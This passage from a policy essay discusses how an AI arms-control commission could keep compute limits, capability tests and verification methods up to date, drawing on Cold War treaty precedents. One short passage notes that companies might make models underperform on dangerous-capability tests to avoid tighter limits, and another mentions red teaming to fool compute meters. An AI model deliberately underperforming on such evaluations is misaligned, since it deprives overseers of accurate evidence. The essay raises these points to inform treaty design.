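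Experts on AI could give away what their government knows about the other side, as with telemetry, or how to build better systems. The second risk is probably greater than it was for the SCC. Nobody could learn to build a better missile from a rule about how much ground to make unusable around an old launch stand. But an engineer who explained why her company's training records switched between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers might reveal a technique that had taken the company months to develop. She might reveal it merely by objecting that a proposed counting rule would not work.

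### How far rules could reduce the risk

A rule on scope would limit the experts to questions that an agreement required them to answer. The SCC followed such a rule in practice. Buchheim said that any American query had to relate directly or indirectly to the terms of an existing agreement. A delegation could not just announce "I would like to know what you are doing over here", since that would lead to "madness". He also thought the United States should not raise matters that were trivial or would use more intelligence resources than they were worth.

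For AI, this rule would stop an expert from asking how a rival laboratory had improved its model if the agreement covered only the amount of compute. It would not help when a permitted subject was sensitive. SALT II dealt with telemetry, so the discussion that Graybeal feared was within the commission's remit. A limit on training compute would similarly make numerical formats a legitimate subject.

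Written questions would give both sides time to think. The SCC's commissioners could send each other written messages between sessions, and the regulations called for advance notice of subjects when possible, but either commissioner could raise any matter within the commission's competence at a meeting. An AI group could be stricter and let experts discuss only questions that both sides had received, for example, two weeks earlier. The recipient could still learn from a written question what the sender did not know, and would have two weeks to study its wording. The rule would also do little to prevent informal remarks over coffee, and the Americans may have learned of the larger Soviet missiles from one.

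An interagency study preceded each American complaint in the SCC. Prior review of this kind offers the most protection for prepared statements. Graybeal said that the need to protect sources largely determined how the delegation raised an issue. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he knew of no case where this need had kept the United States from raising a compliance question and defending its position.

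Graybeal's statement is good evidence that secrecy and useful discussion were compatible, but he had run the American component for its first three years and had reason to think well of it. He also addressed only complaints that the United States wanted to make, and not how much the Soviets learned from them, which he could not have fully known.

These rules would probably prevent most planned disclosures of intelligence, but they would be less effective against an improvised answer from an engineer eager to solve the problem. A delegation could reduce this risk by forbidding one-to-one technical conversations and having experts write down afterwards what they had said, so that the government would at least know what intelligence it had lost. Stricter rules would make the experts less useful, because they need to try out wording and explain why a draft would fail.

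The SCC handled this problem by having an intelligence officer in the delegation. In AI talks, an officer with the same training could recognise a sentence that exposed a satellite or an informant, but might miss the significance of a remark about rounding errors. An AI delegation would need a second adviser who could tell when an ordinary-sounding technical explanation gave away a valuable method. The best-qualified people would be engineers who had recently worked at the leading companies, so the government would again have to deal with their conflicts of interest.

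## Keeping the group and its rules up to date

The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) took just under thirteen months from approving its regulations to initialling its first procedures in June 1974. The work did not require more speed, and two regular sessions a year could keep up with it. According to the text of the 1974 procedures, which the CIA released, the land-based launchers that a country could replace with submarine launchers all dated from before 1964. The country had four months from the start of the new submarine's sea trials to finish dismantling those launchers, or six months to finish dismantling an old submarine.

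AI changes much faster. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model can complete at a set success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that the horizon for an 80 per cent success rate doubled every 4.2 months. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gave a figure of roughly four months. At four months per doubling, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold between two sessions and about ninefold, for example from four hours to 36, in the time the SCC took to draft its first procedures.

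METR, the American non-profit that devised this measure, warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued. The tasks also come mostly from software work, and a model's danger does not increase in proportion to how long it can work.

### Which rules go out of date

Some parts of an AI agreement would need little updating. Addition is the same arithmetic operation however capable the model is, and inspectors could count chips in 2030 much as they would today.

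Capability tests would go out of date fastest. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like environments that humans can solve completely, the best score rose from about 0.5 per cent at the test's release in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent that September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. A treaty that used this test to identify the most capable models could have identified none at one session of a commission and several by the next.

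A limit on training compute would become outdated more slowly. Growth in the time horizon overstates the problem for such a limit, because part of that growth comes from larger training runs, which the limit would stop. The rest comes from better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a fixed limit would gradually allow more capable models, and the parties would have to keep lowering it to hold capability steady.

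| Time since the limit was set | What a limit of 10²⁶ operations is worth in original terms | Limit that would hold capability steady | Equivalent of a 16-chip limit on unmonitored sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 chips |
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 chips |
| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 chips |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Less than one chip |

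The last column shows that revising the rules has limits. After three years the parties would have to monitor individual chips, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at all. This is one reason their draft treaty also restricts research into better methods. A more modest agreement without such restrictions would be useful only for a limited time, however well its experts maintained it.

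Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress at once. If a commission took four years to agree on a limit, as the talks on theatre missile defence did, the limit could be largely obsolete before anyone signed it.

### Changing the rules without a new treaty

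The SCC could revise its 1974 procedures at an ordinary session. The protocol they were attached to let the commission amend them "as it deems appropriate". The two governments still had to agree on any change, but they did not have to reopen the Interim Agreement.

Some of the standards in the 1974 text adjusted without the commission having to change the wording. For example, reactivating a dismantled launcher must not take substantially less time than building a new one, so if construction became faster, the minimum reactivation time would fall too. An AI agreement could similarly require that restoring a disabled chip take about as long as buying and installing a new one, though the experts would still have to agree on how long that was.

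New START treated technical changes differently from political ones. Article XV, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, let the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) agree on changes to the treaty's protocol that "do not affect substantive rights or obligations". Any other change had to go through the same approval process as the treaty itself, which in the United States meant a Senate vote.

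That distinction would be hard to apply to AI, because a change in measurement can determine who is breaking the rules, as in the earlier example of counting 8-bit operations. If such a change put a company over the limit, its government would call it a change in its obligations, even though an engineer might call it a technical correction.

Negotiators could avoid some of these arguments by stating in the treaty which tables a commission may change and by how much. For instance, they might let it raise or lower the compute limit by up to a factor of three in a year and replace any capability test on an agreed list. But legislators would then be approving a range of possible limits in advance, and some would object to giving officials so much discretion.

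The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for a review conference every three years. By their estimate of progress, a given amount of compute would by then do work that takes 27 times as much today. The conference could therefore only deal with larger questions and would have to leave the numbers to the draft's technical body.

### Limits that expire

An expiry date keeps an outdated limit from surviving merely because neither government wants to reopen it. The day after New START expired, an American official told a disarmament conference in Geneva that the limits set in the 2010 treaty were "no longer relevant in 2026". A table of AI limits could become outdated in a year or two.

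The danger is that the parties fail to agree on a replacement. New START's exchange of telemetry needed a new decision each year and lapsed once Russia refused to meet. The treaty's main limits ended in a similar way, since a voluntary extension needs much the same goodwill as a formal one. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. In a statement in Geneva, the United States replied, in effect, that an extension would not have been beneficial even if the treaty had allowed one.

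The most important part of an expiry clause is therefore what happens if the commission cannot agree. The main options, again assuming that the compute needed falls to a third each year, are as follows:

| If there is no agreement | Limit after one year | Its worth in original terms | Who gains from a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit lapses | None | Unlimited | Whoever wants to train larger models |
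| The old limit continues | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | The same side, but more slowly |
| The limit falls to a third | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Whoever wants tighter limits, or has fewer chips |

None of these is neutral. The first is the worst for an agreement meant to last, because one side can end the limit by staying away from a meeting. The third keeps capability roughly steady, but only if the estimate of progress is right. If progress slowed, the limit would become much stricter than either side intended, and the side that suffered would have good reason to leave the agreement.

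As a compromise, the limit could fall by half once and then stay there until the commission agreed on a new figure. Both sides would then have some reason to negotiate, one to raise the limit and the other because the halved limit would slowly lose its value.

The experts would also have to decide how to treat training runs in progress on the expiry date. A 90-day run that began legally in November could break a lower limit in January. Applying the limit in force when the run began would avoid this, but developers would then hurry to start large runs in December. Requiring them to report each run a month in advance would at least give the other side warning.

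In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limit itself has no expiry date, but emergency changes to it expire after thirty days. Unless both the United States and China accepted a change, the old limit would return, so the parties would never be without one. But either government could undo a necessary reduction just by waiting a month.

### Events that trigger a review

A treaty can name events that require the commission to meet. Otherwise, an important discovery made a week after one scheduled review might not be considered until the next.

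New START had a simple trigger of this kind. Under Article V, if either country believed that a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, it could raise the matter in the BCC. It did not have to prove anything first, which made the trigger easy to use. But the article did not require the other country to stop work on the weapon or accept any limit on it. In its February 2026 statement, the United States complained that one nuclear power was still developing a wide range of systems outside the treaty's terms.

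For AI, one useful trigger would be a model that stayed within the compute limit but passed a test meant to identify dangerous models, which would be direct evidence that the limit was too high. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows its technical body to test legally trained models for this purpose. Other triggers might be a published method that halved the compute needed for a given result, or an incident above an agreed level of damage.

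A trigger can also encourage concealment. A company that expected a high test score to lead to a lower limit would have a reason to make its model do badly on the test, or to keep an efficient training method secret. The commission would then see no sign of change in the official evidence, and might know less than it would have without the trigger.

The two sides might also disagree about whether the event had occurred, for example whether the new method had halved the compute or only worked on small models. Letting either side call a review on its own judgement, as in New START, would avoid that argument. A hostile government could then call reviews constantly to tie up the other side's experts, but a cap would deal with this fairly easily. Scher and colleagues cap surprise inspections at 20 a year in any one country, and two extra reviews a year for each side might be enough.

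### Working between sessions

The SCC's twice-yearly reports on launchers were frequent enough for submarines. But the 90-day training run in the earlier example could begin and end between two sessions, and the commission would learn about it only after the model was already in use.

A technical group that worked all year could receive reports as things happened. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have countries update their registers of large chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Experts could also answer small questions quickly, such as how to count a new chip that used a number format the rules did not mention. Otherwise a company might have to wait months for an answer or make up its own.

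The experts might begin to make policy. A series of sensible answers could add up to a rule that neither government had approved, and companies would already have spent money relying on it. Frequent contact would also give the experts more chances to reveal secrets. As a safeguard, each answer could be provisional. It would take effect after two weeks if neither commissioner objected, and lapse unless the next session confirmed it. Busy commissioners might still let a bad answer through.

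### The Group of Scientific Experts

The best precedent for experts keeping their methods up to date comes from seismology. Governments that wanted to ban underground nuclear tests needed to detect explosions from a distance and tell them apart from earthquakes. Experts who met in Geneva in 1958 could not agree on how many doubtful events a proposed network would leave for inspectors. The Soviet estimate was 20 a year and the American estimate was 100.

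*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a participant's account, describes how two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded after another expert meeting in July 1973 that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Other delegations supported the Swedish idea of a permanent group with a clear mandate, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its task was to design a network of stations, a way to send their data and centres to analyse it. Negotiators would not finish the test-ban treaty it was preparing for until twenty years later.

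The Group ran three large trials, mainly using natural earthquakes. In the first trial, in 1984, countries exchanged brief measurements, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged the much larger recordings of the ground's movement. Four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area, analysed the data.

Like the SCC, the Group held formal sessions about twice a year but did much of its work between them. Its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989) describes how it built up to the second trial. A coordinator would send out instructions by November, and from January to March 1990 countries would exchange data on only one day a week. The Group would then review the results and revise the instructions before trying anything larger.

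The experts also gave the centres three days of data from the 1984 trial, so that each could produce a list of earthquakes for comparison. By August 1989 Sweden and the Soviet Union had finished all three days, the United States had finished one, and Australia was still fixing its software. Canada circulated a program for detecting signals automatically. Britain found that the Canadian program compared well with its own, but Australia and the United States were less impressed.

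The full trial ran from April to June 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries. The Group's preliminary results, in a report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), were mixed:

- Fewer than 2 per cent of some 36,000 messages contained format errors, but about a fifth of the reported signals arrived after the deadline.
- The centres could not match more than half of the reported signals to any event.
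- All four centres reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final lists, and at least three reported 60 per cent.
- About half the stations were in and around Europe, so the network picked up many quarry blasts there but covered Africa and South America thinly.

The disagreement between the centres was probably the most valuable finding. If they had first compared their lists during an argument over a suspected nuclear test, each government could have cited the list it preferred. There was no such argument in 1991, so the experts could treat the differences as a technical problem.

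The third trial began in January 1995 with a single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia, so there were no longer four lists to reconcile. More than 50 countries took part. The staff added functions every few months while the centre was running. By February 2000, its reviewed bulletins had listed 99,212 events. The Group held its last meeting in August 1996, as the treaty negotiations were ending. The centre's software then went in stages to the organisation in Vienna building the treaty's permanent monitoring system.

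The precedent has limits. The Group agreed on the second trial in 1987 but did not run it in full until 1991, and a delay that long would be far too slow for AI. Earthquakes also behave much as they did in 1976, so lessons from one trial still applied to the next. And in 1991 the Group had not yet taken up the most contentious question, how to decide whether an event was an explosion. It had made most progress on collecting and sharing data, which required less political agreement.

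### Shared exercises for AI

American and Chinese experts could use the Group's method without following its timetable. Seismologists could practise on earthquakes because everyone could record them and they revealed nothing about anyone's weapons. AI experts could similarly practise on models that companies release for download, as one of the proposals for a US–China working group suggests.

An exercise could also cover the records of a training run. The two sides might start with one day's records from a small run made for the purpose and calculate the total compute separately. If their totals differed by a third, one side might have included repeated calculations that the other had left out. It would be much better to discover this in an exercise than in a dispute over a real model.

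Baker and colleagues make a related argument about the equipment for checking an AI agreement. Many of the devices they describe do not exist yet, and others have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them. They call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which experts act as cheaters. They expect this work to determine whether governments will have several tested methods to choose from or only a few untested ones.

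Red teaming is the hardest kind of exercise to share. An American expert who showed how to fool a power meter would help both sides improve the meter, but would also teach Chinese engineers how to fool meters already installed. Each country would probably do this work at home first and share only the weaknesses it could fix.

Exercises can also become a substitute for an agreement. Governments that do not want limits can point to a busy programme of tests as proof that they take the problem seriously. The Group's experience only partly supports this worry. The Group worked for most of two decades with little prospect of a treaty, but when serious negotiations began in the 1990s, its experts had a working design to offer. To keep exercises useful, the commission could require each one to end with a proposed change to a written procedure, or a statement that none was necessary.

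Both sides would also benefit from reanalyzing the same set of old records every year, because they could then tell whether a different answer came from a change in their methods or in the models. The Group did something similar when it reused data from 1984. The old records would gradually become less like current training runs, so the experts would have to add new ones each year.

### Rotating the experts

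An engineer's knowledge of how companies train models may be badly out of date after two years in a government office. A government could prevent this through regular rotation, either by bringing people in from the laboratories for fixed terms or by sending its own experts to work in a laboratory for a few months at a time.

The first method draws on a small pool of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of compute to develop a leading model. Few companies would willingly lend one of those people.

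Sending officials into laboratories is more practical. The officials would already have clearances, so there would be no need to repeat a long security investigation for each newcomer. But the host company could choose what to show them, and some officials would start to think of it as their next employer. Moving each official through two or three competing companies would reduce both problems, provided the companies trusted them not to disclose what they had seen elsewhere.

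The Group of Scientific Experts offers a third model. A visiting-scientist programme at the prototype centre in Arlington brought in researchers from many countries to help develop, run and evaluate the centre. Many who trained there later supported the permanent system in Vienna. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's experts into a company's data centre, but both might accept a small joint laboratory with only publicly available models.

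Rotating members erodes a team's memory of its past decisions. If a team of six served staggered two-year terms, one member would leave every four months, and members would have served only a year on average. If clearance took nine months, the government would also need two or three successors under investigation at any time. Newcomers would know more about current models than the people they replaced, but they would not know why an earlier team had rejected a convenient-looking definition. The other side's experts might remember, especially if they had stayed in their posts.

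The Group kept many of the same people for a long time. Dahlman became its chairman in 1983 and still held the post in 1991. He, Console and at least two others attended both the 1973 meeting and the Group's last meeting 23 years later. They kept working as seismologists between sessions, so they stayed in the field through the change from telex messages to satellite links. An AI team could similarly have two or three permanent members who regularly return to technical work, and a larger number who serve for a year or two.
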